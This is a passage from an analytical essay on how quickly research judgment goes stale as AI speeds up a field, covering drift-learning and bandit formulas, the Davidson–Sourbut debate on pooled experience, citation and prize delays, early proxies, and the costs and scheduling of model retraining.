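The table applies the formulas to the student's group, with a single cut-off as its rule (*d* = 1).

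| | Old pace | *k* = 10, ten times the outcomes | *k* = 10, no extra outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Outcomes per year | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Drift per outcome (Δ) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Best number of outcomes to use | 63 | 63 | 14 |
| Period they cover | 38 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| Error | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

If outcomes keep pace with the field, the group discards old ones ten times as fast in calendar time and loses no accuracy. If they don't, its error grows by a factor of the cube root of 10, or about 2.15, and it can keep the increase that small only by relying on fewer past outcomes. If it kept using its last 63 outcomes, its error would be 0.76, because those outcomes span three years, in which the field now moves as far as it used to in thirty.

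If the field speeds up by *k* and outcomes speed up by *m*, error changes by a factor of (*k*/*m*)^(1/3). At METR's main estimate of *k* = 2 for Anthropic, error would rise by 26% even if outcomes had not sped up at all. Because the formula contains *d* and Δ only as a product, a group could offset a tenfold rise in drift per outcome by replacing its nine-feature score with a single cut-off on one feature. It would lose the information in the other eight features, but with so few outcomes it might not have been able to learn their weights anyway.

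The cube root applies when outcomes are noisy, as they usually are in research, where a good project can fail through bad luck. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) covers the case without noise, in which some rule in the learner's set is always right, though which one may change. The luck term then shrinks faster, roughly as *d*/*n*, and the best achievable error grows as √(*d*Δ), so a tenfold rise in drift per outcome multiplies it by about 3.2. The error is still lower than with noise. If *d* is 1 and Δ rises from 0.001 to 0.01, √(*d*Δ) goes from 0.03 to 0.10, while (*d*Δ)^(1/3) goes from 0.10 to 0.22.

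In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts sorted by month to measure how quickly text loses value as training data. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text were only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. They also showed that the proportional loss grows with the size of the dataset, so the half-life isn't fixed, and even an unlimited amount of old data is only as useful as a limited amount of new data.

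Valavi and colleagues advise small firms to build up a store of data, and firms with a large flow of new data to discard the oldest. The formula for *n* leads to the same conclusion. If drift per year is fixed, the best period to learn from is inversely proportional to the cube root of the feedback rate, so a group with eight times as many outcomes a year should look back half as far. An AI company with ten years of experiment logs therefore has less of a lead over a newcomer than one might expect from the size of its archive, provided the newcomer can produce enough fresh results.

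### Outcomes of projects that nobody tried

So far the learner has seen every outcome, whatever it chose. A research group sees only the outcomes of the projects it runs, not those it rejects. Mathematicians study this problem as the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces *K* slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it.

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) let the machines' average payouts change by up to *V* in total over *T* rounds. They compared the gambler with someone who always knows which machine is currently best. In the worst case, even a very good strategy falls short by a total of about (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3), where *K* is the number of machines. Dividing by *T* gives the average shortfall per round, (*KV*/*T*)^(1/3). Since *V*/*T* is the drift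 per round, this is the earlier formula with *K* in place of *d*. A tenfold rise in drift per outcome again multiplies the average shortfall by 2.15.

To see why no strategy can escape this, imagine that one machine is slightly better than the rest, and that which machine it is changes at random just before a gambler could have worked it out. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) uses this construction, with a change every *K*^(1/3)(*T*/*V*)^(2/3) rounds. In terms of the drift per round, Δ, that is *K*^(1/3)/Δ^(2/3), which has the same form as the best number of past outcomes to use. If the changes came less often, the gambler could find the best machine and profit from it for a while. If they came more often, the machines would have to differ by less to keep the total change the same, so a wrong choice would cost the gambler less.

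Automation might make individual experiments more reliable, for example by repeating each one many times, but this would solve only part of the problem. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) divides the loss into two parts, one from estimating payouts and one from checking machines that may have improved while nobody was playing them. Less noise reduces the first part, but the second remains even with no noise. A laboratory that gave up on a method last year won't learn that it now works unless someone tries it again. The laboratory therefore has to use some of its experiments to test options it currently rates as poor, and more of them as the field speeds up.

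### Whether shared experience is enough

AI systems may see many more outcomes than a person because they can pool them. Tom Davidson and Oliver Sourbut debated this in 2025, following Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Sourbut objected that skill requires direct experience of the subject, so experimenting with computer chips alone would not make anyone better at chemistry. He expected AI systems to start no higher than human expert level where relevant data were plentiful, and no higher than human novice level where they were not.

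Davidson agreed that AI systems would be weakest where they had least experience, but expected this to cause little delay. He argued that AI needs experience only of AI research to speed up that research, and could gather more of it in a year than an expert does in a lifetime. Sourbut replied that more data does not necessarily mean more of the right experience, because taste for frontier work has to come from contact with frontier experiments, firsthand or secondhand. He thought this might be the crux of their disagreement.

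Davidson accepted that frontier experience should count for more, but pointed out that human experts have little of it either. He suggested that if a field needs 1,000 experiments to advance one step, a human expert might typically experience 10 of them, while AI systems that share everything would experience all 1,000. Sourbut agreed, but added that people also learn from one another and probably pass on a good deal within a single laboratory. By the end, he thought that he and Davidson had basically the same model and somewhat different guesses about its parameters.

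The formula shows roughly how much those guesses matter. With a hundred times as many outcomes per step of progress, drift per outcome is a hundred times smaller and error is about 4.6 times smaller. If the human expert learns as much from colleagues' reports as from another 90 experiments, the AI systems' advantage in outcomes shrinks to tenfold, and error differs by a factor of 2.15. If only 10 of the 1,000 experiments are close enough to the frontier to be informative, and the expert's 10 all are, AI systems have no advantage.

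Pooling also helps less when copies of one system run similar experiments. The theory assumes independent outcomes, and a thousand runs that vary the same two settings may be only as informative as a few dozen independent ones. A laboratory can gain from pooling only once, because when every copy already sees every result, it can get more outcomes only by running more experiments.

Epoch AI's work partly supports Sourbut's concern about the frontier. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that improvements whose value depends on scale helped little or did harm in small tests. A system that learned its taste only from small experiments would learn to reject some of the best ideas. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the evidence for such a bottleneck shaky and describes plausible ways for automated researchers to overcome it.

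### A model of taste as a stock

Sourbut describes taste as a stock that experiments add to and progress depletes, but he gives no equations. One simple way to formalise the idea is to let progress be *cTE*, where *T* now stands for taste, *E* is the number of experiments a year, and *c* is a constant. Doubling taste then has the same effect on progress as doubling the number of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn define experimental taste in much the same way, as a multiplier on the computing power available for experiments.

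Suppose each experiment adds an amount *a* to taste, and each unit of progress makes a fraction *δ* of existing taste obsolete. The yearly loss is *δ* × *cTE* × *T*, so

d*T*/d*t* = *aE* − *δcET*²

Taste stops changing when the two terms are equal, at *T* = √(*a*/(*δc*)), which does not depend on the number of experiments. A laboratory that runs a hundred times as many experiments loses and replaces taste a hundred times as fast, so it ends up with the same taste and a hundred times the progress. The same is true for any equation in which the gain and the loss are both proportional to the number of experiments. If taste also fades for reasons tied to the calendar, such as changing chip prices, running more experiments improves it, because the laboratory relearns more between changes.

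Now suppose that only certain outcomes improve taste, and that they arrive at a fixed rate of *F* a year however many experiments the laboratory runs. The equation becomes

d*T*/d*t* = *aF* − *δcET*²

Taste settles at √(*aF*/(*δcE*)). Progress settles at √(*acFE*/*δ*), so it grows only as the square root of *E*. In the table, taste and progress both equal 1 at the original number of experiments.

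| Experiments | Taste if all of them teach | Progress if all of them teach | Taste with fixed feedback | Progress with fixed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

With fixed feedback, more experiments therefore always bring more progress, but at a falling rate. As taste gets worse, each experiment contributes less, but the field also moves less per experiment, so the remaining taste lasts for more experiments. The square root may be too pessimistic once taste is very poor, because a laboratory that picked experiments at random would still find something. Taste could fall no further than that, and progress would again grow in proportion to *E*. However, the model leaves out the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find, which would slow progress in both cases.

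Feedback could also grow, but more slowly than experiments. With a hundred times the experiments and ten times the feedback, progress would be about 32 times as fast.

The slowdown would take time to appear. Suppose that taste has a half-life of four years at the old pace, and a laboratory suddenly runs a hundred times as many experiments with no extra feedback. Its taste is unchanged at first, so progress is a hundred times as fast. After about three weeks taste has halved, and after three months progress is down to 20 times the old pace and still falling towards 10. Anyone who judged from the first few weeks would greatly overestimate how long the initial speed-up would last.

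The model also clarifies the disagreement between Davidson and Sourbut. If one experiment in a hundred is close enough to the frontier to teach anything, and that share stays constant, the average gain per experiment falls to *a*/100 and taste settles at a tenth of its former level. Progress is slower but still grows in proportion to *E*. The square root appears only if the share keeps shrinking as the laboratory runs more experiments. Sourbut's objection is therefore strongest if extra computing power goes mostly into small experiments.

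Learning more from each outcome can make up for having fewer of them, since taste depends on *a* times *F*. Sourbut notes in his 2025 essay *You can't skip exploration* that neural networks, as usually trained, need far more examples than people do, though he thinks larger models may be closing the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that something is improving quickly, because the computing multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only about every 15 months throughout. And because every model faces the same eight tasks, the test can detect gains in taste but not losses caused by a moving frontier.

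### Feedback that grows with computing power

Whether the first or the second equation fits an automated laboratory depends on what the laboratory learns from. Computing power lets it do many small training runs, automatic tests and simulated experiments, which Sourbut treats as a partial substitute for real ones. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes an AI scientist called Albert that investigates virtual worlds with three to six simulated instruments and has up to 24 hours to form a theory. A laboratory could run thousands of such worlds at once. ARIA stresses that they are not real laboratories, and that the results test how a system searches for hidden rules under controlled conditions. Such practice might improve general habits of investigation, but it would teach little about which real materials are worth studying.

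Near-frontier training runs are the hardest kind to classify. If each uses 1% of the computing power of the largest training run, a laboratory with a research budget equal to that largest run can do 100 of them. If the budget and the largest run both grow tenfold, the laboratory can still do only 100. Eth and Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that more efficient algorithms could raise that number on the same hardware. That would not happen if the same advances moved the frontier to techniques that work only in larger runs.

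Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes. In a second model, which accounted for the need to scale up experiments as the largest AI models grow, each was of limited use without the other. Data on four companies over ten years are too limited to show which model is right.

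| Kind of feedback | Does it grow with computing power? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests of code, and proof checking | Yes | Whether the problem was worth solving |
| Small training runs | Yes | Effects that appear only in large models |
| Simulated experiments | Yes | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Near-frontier training runs | Only if research computing grows faster than the largest runs | Options too expensive to try |
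| Records of past experiments | No, though a system can study them more closely | Changes since they were made |
| Physical and clinical experiments | Very little, since they need equipment, materials or patients | Options too slow or expensive to try |
| People's use of a finished product | No, it grows with the number of users | Ideas that never became products |
| Later research that builds on a result | Only if that research also speeds up, and often after years of delay | Good work that nobody noticed |

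The feedback in the first three rows mostly helps a system learn to design and interpret experiments, while the feedback in the last two is more useful for learning which problems were worth choosing. An automated laboratory could therefore remain good at experiments while its choice of problems went out of date. It would have trouble detecting this because most of its daily results would confirm that its experiments were working.

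## Comparing the wait for outcomes with the life of a research regime

Suppose the student decided in 2020 to spend a year labelling emails, and learned only in 2022 that this had worked better than redesigning the model would have. By then the group had a ready-made language model, and more labelled emails barely helped. The finding would have been no more useful if a hundred other groups had reported it that month. Plentiful feedback therefore helps only if it arrives before the field changes. When judgment has a half-life of six months, almost everything researchers could learn from citations and prizes comes too late. They then have to rely on early signs of success, which steers them toward work that produces results quickly.

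### The share of heuristics that outlast the wait

Let *L* be the outcome latency and *h* the half-life of a field's heuristics. If heuristics fail at a constant rate, the share still sound when the verdict arrives is

2^(−*L*/*h*)

After a two-year wait, 76% remains if the half-life is five years and 6% if it is six months. Halving the wait to one year raises the 6% to 25%.

If a field speeds up by a factor of *k* and the wait stays the same, the share is raised to the power *k*. At a *k* of 2, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, the share falls from 76% to 57%. At a *k* of 10, it falls to 6%. If the wait also becomes *k* times shorter, the share does not change.

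The formula is less reliable when many heuristics fail together at the end of a research regime. Suppose each regime lasts exactly *R* years, a laboratory makes its choices evenly throughout, and each outcome takes *L* years to arrive. The share of choices whose outcomes arrive within the same regime is 1 − *L*/*R*, or zero if *L* is longer than *R*. With a two-year wait, that share is 60% in a five-year regime and zero in an eighteen-month one. In the eighteen-month regime, cutting the wait from three years to two would not raise the share, whereas under a constant failure rate every cut helps.

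The table applies the constant-rate formula to seven kinds of outcome. The wait for citations is the typical "impact time" that *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact* (Wang, Song and Barabási, 2013) estimates for one medical journal. The wait for a Nobel Prize is the average given in *Interdisciplinarity* (2018). The other waits are illustrative round figures, since they depend heavily on the size of the training run or on the disease. A week is plausible for a leaderboard, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records new models on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026.

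| Outcome | Wait | Still sound if *h* is 5 years | Still sound if *h* is 6 months | Source of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small training run | 1 day | over 99% | over 99% | Illustrative |
| Leaderboard result | 1 week | over 99% | 97% | Illustrative, given how often Arena adds models |
| Frontier-scale training run | 3 months | 97% | 71% | Illustrative |
| Replication by another group | 1 year | 87% | 25% | Illustrative |
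| Citations | 3 years | 66% | 2% | Wang and colleagues |
| Large clinical trial | 4 years | 57% | 0.4% | Illustrative |
| Nobel Prize | 20 years | 6% | practically none | *Interdisciplinarity* |

A long wait for outcomes does little harm in a field that changes slowly. If conclusions in medicine have a half-life of 45 years, as Poynard and colleagues estimated for liver disease, 94% of them outlast a four-year trial. Even if medicine moved ten times as fast, 54% would. AI research changes faster, but most of its experiments also finish sooner. The danger there is greatest for choices about which problems to study, because those take longest to judge.

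### How long recognition takes

Citations are one of the few records of whether other researchers found a problem worth solving, and they build up slowly. Wang and colleagues modelled a paper's citations using three factors: papers with many citations attract more, every paper's novelty fades, and some papers matter more to the research community than others. They call the last factor fitness, λ. In their model, a paper eventually receives *m*(e^λ − 1) citations, where *m* is 30, and *m*(e^(λ/2) − 1) of these arrive by its impact time. A paper that ends up with about 50 citations (λ = 1) therefore has 38% of them by its impact time, while one that ends up with about 500 (λ = 2.87) has only 19%. The three years in the table are enough for an early indication of a paper's importance, but that indication is least complete for the most important work.

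They also found that early citations predict long-term citations fairly well for most papers, but not for those that end up most cited. Their model can shorten the wait for outcomes. It used the first five years of citations to predict a range for each paper's citation count 25 years later, and 93.5% of physics papers from the 1960s fell within their range. But if heuristics have a half-life of six months, only about one in a thousand would survive those five years.

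Some papers wait much longer. Bibliometricians use the term Sleeping Beauty for a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then becomes popular. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) scored 22 million papers on how strongly they show this pattern. For each paper, it drew a straight line from the citations in the first year to those in the most-cited year. It then added up how far the paper fell below the line each year, dividing each gap by that year's citations (or by one, if there were none). A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero, while one with no citations for ten years and then ten in the eleventh scores 45.

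The scores showed no natural gap between Sleeping Beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers became influential more than 50 years after publication. Citations to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis rose sharply in 2002. Randomly reshuffling citations in physics produced no score above 30, so chance and the growth of the literature do not explain the extreme cases.

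Researchers don't need to keep every ignored paper under review. According to *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019), a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one in a thousand chance of becoming a Sleeping Beauty. Someone who dismissed all such papers would nearly always be right, but would miss some of the most valuable ones.

For about 80% of the top thousand Sleeping Beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Pearson's method drew new attention in 2002 because other fields had begun to need it, not because it had improved. A change of regime can therefore make an old choice look good as well as bad, and no fixed waiting period guarantees that we judge the choice correctly.

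Prizes take longest. In *The Nobel Prize delay*, Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014) compared Nobel Prizes awarded before 1940 with those awarded after 1985. The share of prizes given more than 20 years after the discovery rose from 11% to 60% in physics, from 15% to 52% in chemistry, and from 24% to 49% in medicine. They suspect that groundbreaking discoveries have become rarer, so committees choose older ones. They think it less likely that the delay grew because more discoveries now compete for a fixed number of prizes.

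In either case, much of the delay is time spent in a queue, and specialists often know a discovery's value long before the committee acts. For the Higgs boson, though, nearly all of the wait was for evidence. Physicists predicted the particle in the 1960s and detected it in 2012, and the prize followed a year later.

### How long a leading method or benchmark lasts

In machine learning, how long a regime lasts depends on what the heuristic is about. Advice about which model to use for hard problems may go out of date in two months. On Epoch AI's index of language models, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes in the lead are smaller than the index's margin of error, so the true leads are probably somewhat longer. All of these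 models use the transformer design, which has been in use since 2017, so the advice to build on a transformer has lasted nine years.

Published evidence about particular models can be out of date by the time it appears. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) examined 40 research records and found that the newest model named in each was typically about nine months old at publication. If each leading model held the top spot for seven weeks, the lead would change five or six times in nine months. The sample was not random, and according to the paper, a model's age does not by itself make a conclusion obsolete. A finding about why a method works may still hold after newer models replace the one used to test it.

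Researchers keep using a model long after newer models surpass it. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked the use of 62 language models as tools in scientific papers. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays above half its peak, and found that lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year. At that rate, they halve every 2.7 years. Use peaked 4.0 years after release for models from 2019 and 1.5 years for those from 2023.

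Part of this shortening may arise because the record ends in 2025. Trišović could follow models from 2019 for about six and a half years, but those from 2023 for only two and a half. For every release year from 2019 to 2023, the peak falls between 57% and 64% of the way through the available record, as might happen if the record's length determined when the peak appeared. But 57 of the 62 models had a clear peak, so most of the newer ones probably did start to decline early. The downward trend is credible, but 23% a year may be too steep.

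Benchmarks tend to last longer than leading models. Epoch AI says they typically saturate (the best models all score near the top) within one to three years. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a discussion among its staff, the host says that most benchmarks last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking, says that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years.

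The systematic evidence in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is less dramatic. The paper classed 29 of 60 text benchmarks as saturated because the scores of their top five models were too close to tell apart reliably. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain. If benchmarks saturated at a constant rate, at least 75% of the older group should have been saturated, given the share in the younger group. Some benchmarks may stay unsaturated for years, or the sample may leave out those that developers abandoned early, since most had to appear in at least five developers' reports. The measure also treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had only 100, so it may class benchmarks as saturated when their top scores reliably differ.

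A whole approach to designing benchmarks can also become obsolete. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old approach as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take human experts several hours. It calls this approach obsolete and recommends tasks that are longer, are harder to grade, include pictures, or are too hard for any human to solve. Such tasks take more time and money to build, and long tasks and hard grading also delay the results. Faster progress can therefore lengthen the wait for a useful score, because it makes the quick tests obsolete first.

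### What early proxies cost in accuracy

A proxy is an early sign that stands in for a later outcome. Suppose the final verdict takes two years and a proxy takes six months. One rough way to compare them is to score each one's accuracy from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty), then multiply that score by the share of heuristics still sound when the result arrives. A proxy that agrees with the final verdict 75% of the time scores 0.5 before the multiplication.

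| | Half-life 5 years | Half-life 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict after 2 years | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Proxy after 6 months, right 75% of the time | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy at which the proxy is as good as waiting | 91% | 56% |

A laboratory in a slow field should wait for outcomes unless it has an excellent proxy for them, but in a fast field even a proxy barely better than guessing is preferable to waiting. This assumes that the proxy's errors are random and that its accuracy is known, and both assumptions are often wrong.

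Judging papers by citation velocity, the rate at which they gather citations, shortens the wait for outcomes to about a year. *TastyBench*, an early test of research taste, ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by their average monthly citations over the first 15 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 predicted this ranking poorly from descriptions of the papers' core ideas. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the citation ranking. This is little evidence of how the models compare with researchers, because no people took the test.

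TastyBench calls citation velocity a flawed proxy because it may reflect an author's fame or access to computing power. Its list contained only published papers whose experiments had worked, and its minimum of 20 citations excluded work that few people had cited yet. The citation-trained judges described earlier have a similar problem with recent papers.

Leaderboard scores arrive even sooner. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained models to predict which of two ideas would score better on a given benchmark. They used 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards in natural language processing. As in Tong and colleagues' test, an answer counted only if the model chose correctly with the two ideas shown in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored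 77.1%, and the much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

The 77.1% does not show that such judgment lasts, because the training and test ideas came from the same years. Mule and colleagues also tested 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results reported in 2024 or later. The trained model fell to 45.7%, about level with GPT-5 at 46.0%, and their best variant reached 49.1%. The new pairs were probably harder, since GPT-5 also lost 15 points despite having no special training that could go out of date. But the trained model also lost its 16-point lead over GPT-5, and either the change of field or the later date could be responsible. Testing on later pairs from language processing alone would separate the two effects.

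Leaderboard scores are a proxy, so even a perfect forecast of them would favour ideas that suit an existing benchmark. An idea that needs a new kind of test would not appear in the data.

Small training runs can mislead in the same way. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the training budget, so a laboratory that adopted only tenfold improvements would have rejected the transformer after a small test and accepted it after a larger one.

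Medical statisticians have studied this problem longest, under the name of surrogate outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking either of two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, once it is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds no information about the real outcome, so a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is not enough. Early citation counts fail this condition if a software tool and a theoretical paper with the same count after a year have different prospects.

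Researchers can check a proxy only against final outcomes, so checking it takes as long as the wait it was meant to avoid. By then the relationship between the two may have changed, as it did for the journal *Cell*. Wang and colleagues estimated that its papers from 1996 would eventually receive about 366 citations each, and those from about a decade later 573. But over much the same period its impact factor, which counts citations in the first two years, fell from almost 39 to about 30. Anyone who judged the papers by the impact factor would have concluded that they were getting worse, when they had become more influential but slower to attract citations, with the typical impact time rising from 2.4 years to 4.

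### Work that pays off late

Random errors average out as a laboratory collects more outcomes, but a preference for quick results does not. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 quick projects and 50 slow ones, and half of each kind are good. After six months it sees promising results from 80% of the good quick projects, 10% of the good slow ones and 10% of the bad ones of either kind. Quick projects appear to succeed 45% of the time and slow ones 10%, although both are equally likely to be good. The figures would be the same with a thousand projects. If the laboratory then starts fewer slow projects, it collects fewer of the late outcomes that could correct the mistake.

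A laboratory is less likely to mistake a slow project for a failed one if it records at the start when each project should yield useful results, and compares it only with others on the same schedule. Following a few projects to the end, whatever their early results, also helps. Neither measure makes the late outcomes arrive sooner.

No amount of computing power can remove some waits. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, and physicists had to wait for a machine that could detect the Higgs boson. Unexpected observations are also slow to judge, because researchers must first work out what they have found. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) reports that the Nobel committee took more than twice as long to reward discoveries that scientists observed before they understood them as it took to reward discoveries that theory had predicted. When a result's value depends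 on whether another discipline will need it, as with Pearson's method, researchers can't run an experiment to find out.

Automation could still speed up parts of this work, such as analysing trial data or designing the detector. But if it speeds up the rest of the field more, the people choosing slow projects will have to rely on heuristics that haven't been tested against recent outcomes.

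## Retraining without losing earlier knowledge

An AI system doesn't benefit from a research outcome, even one that arrives in time, until somebody updates the system. A laboratory can do this in seconds by adding the result to the text the model reads, or over months by training a new model. If *k* is 10, a simple cost model suggests updating three to ten times as often as before, depending on how much more the research is worth. But neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new, and some of the old knowledge behind research judgment should be discarded.

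### Four ways to update a research model

The quickest way to update a model is to put new material in its context, the text it reads before it answers. Suppose a laboratory summarises its latest 500 experiments in 400 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives $5.00 per million tokens of input for the company's chat-latest model, and $0.50 for input that OpenAI has recently processed and stored. Reading the summaries would cost $1 the first time and $0.10 each time after that. The network doesn't change, so it forgets nothing. But the model has to reread the summaries for every decision, and 10,000 decisions a month would cost about $1,000. The context is also limited in size. Inkling, a model from the AI company Thinking Machines, accepts up to a million tokens, enough for 2,500 such summaries.

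Fine-tuning trains an existing model on a small, specialised set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and gets a reward for the good ones. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists Thinking Machines' price for training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as $0.40 per million tokens, rising to $0.44 in July 2026. At the higher price, three passes through the 500 summaries would cost 26 cents. Reinforcement learning costs more. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, an older reasoning model, so a ten-hour run would cost $1,000.

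Fine-tuning can change how a model ranks experiments, but it adds little background knowledge, and its effects last only as long as the base model is available. OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and will keep customers' fine-tuned models running only until it retires their base models. A laboratory that hadn't saved the outcomes its model was trained on would then have nothing to train a replacement on.

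A model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of general text, and continued pretraining resumes that training on newer text. The last option is to train a new base model from scratch. Companies rarely publish what either costs, but a rough estimate is possible. Inkling uses 41 billion parameters for each token and was trained on over 45 trillion tokens, according to Doubleword, which sells access to it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $15 million. Continued pretraining on 1% as much text would cost about $150,000. Neither figure includes staff, failed runs or collecting the text.

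| Method | Rough time | Example of computing cost | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New material in context | Seconds | $1 for 200,000 tokens, then 10 cents per reading | Only the answers given with that material in view |
| Fine-tuning | Hours to days | Under $1 for a small supervised run, $1,000 for ten hours of reinforcement learning | Preferences and habits on similar tasks |
| Continued pretraining | Days to weeks | About $150,000 (estimate) | Broad background knowledge |
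| New base model | Months | About $15 million (estimate) | Everything, including earlier fine-tuning |

Computing may be the smallest expense of the two cheaper methods. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) also count the expense of having experts collect and clean the data and deploy the new model, as well as the risk that the new model performs worse than the old one.

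### How often to update

A laboratory that updates too often wastes money on updates, and one that updates too rarely wastes it on badly chosen experiments. Let each update cost *C*, including staff time. Suppose that stale judgment costs nothing just after an update, and that the monthly loss then grows by *s* with each month that passes. After *t* months the laboratory is losing *st* a month, so over an interval of *T* months it loses *sT*²/2. The average monthly cost of updates and losses together is

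*C*/*T* + *sT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest when *C*/*T*² equals *s*/2, which gives

*T* = √(2*C*/*s*)

The average cost is then √(2*Cs*) a month, half from updates and half from stale judgment. Ford Harris derived the same formula in 1913 to work out how much stock a business should order at a time.

If an update costs $100,000 and the monthly loss grows by *s* = $10,000 each month, the best interval between updates is 4.5 months. When the field speeds up tenfold, judgment goes out of date as much in one month as it used to in ten, so *s* rises to $100,000, assuming a month of the laboratory's research is worth the same as before. If its value also rises tenfold, each bad choice wastes ten times as much, and *s* rises to $1 million.

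In the table, one unit of progress is what the field used to achieve in a month.

| | Old pace | *k* = 10, only drift speeds up | *k* = 10, value per month also rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 4.5 months | 1.4 months | 0.45 months |
| Units of progress between updates | 4.5 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Cost per month | $45,000 | $141,000 | $447,000 |
| Cost per unit of the field's progress | $45,000 | $14,000 | $45,000 |
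| Cost relative to the value of the laboratory's research | 1 | 3.2 | 1 |

If only drift speeds up, the laboratory updates about three times as often, but the field moves three times as far between updates, so its judgment is staler on average. The cost of staying current falls by two thirds per unit of the field's progress, but a laboratory whose own research hasn't sped up pays three times as much to stay current while producing the same research. If the value of its research rises too, it updates ten times as often, and staying current costs the same per unit of progress as before.

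An interval of 0.45 months is about two weeks, and preparing the new model may take that long. If preparation takes *τ* months, the model's judgment is already *τ* months old on its first day of use, which adds *sτ* to the monthly cost. A two-week delay adds $5,000 a month at the old pace. When *s* is $1 million, it adds $500,000, more than the combined cost of the updates and the staleness between them. Halving the delay would then save roughly twice as much as halving the price of an update.

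The formula also assumes that losses keep growing, but they can't exceed what the laboratory would lose by choosing experiments at random. If that limit is less than √(2*Cs*) a month, or $45,000 at the old pace, the laboratory should not update at all.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) offers a more general version of this trade-off, which calculates staleness from the questions users actually ask. Drift in speech recognition would therefore not be a reason to update a model that only advises on sorting emails.

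Regol and colleagues prove that over *T* periods, the best schedule has at most *T* − √(*α*/*g*) updates. Here *α* is the cost of an update divided by the cost of getting every decision wrong for one period, and *g* is the most that error rates can differ between models trained one period apart. For 12 months, with *α* = 1 and *g* = 0.01, the limit is two updates, although the best schedule has none. Even updating every month would avoid losses of at most 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 12), or 0.78, times the cost of a single update. They also built a method that forecasts the accuracy of current and future models from the few past models available, and it beat the existing alternatives on seven datasets.

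In *How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates*, Sima, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few updates are enough. In a field that doesn't change, a model that retrains after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on outcomes has at most twice the total error of one that retrains after every outcome. In a field that drifts gradually, the number of updates needed per outcome grows roughly as the cube root of the drift per outcome. Ten times the drift therefore requires about 2.2 times as many updates, compared with 3.2 times under the square-root formula. This many updates are needed to match the best known guarantee for constant retraining, which itself gets worse as drift increases.

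### Fixed schedules and drift alarms

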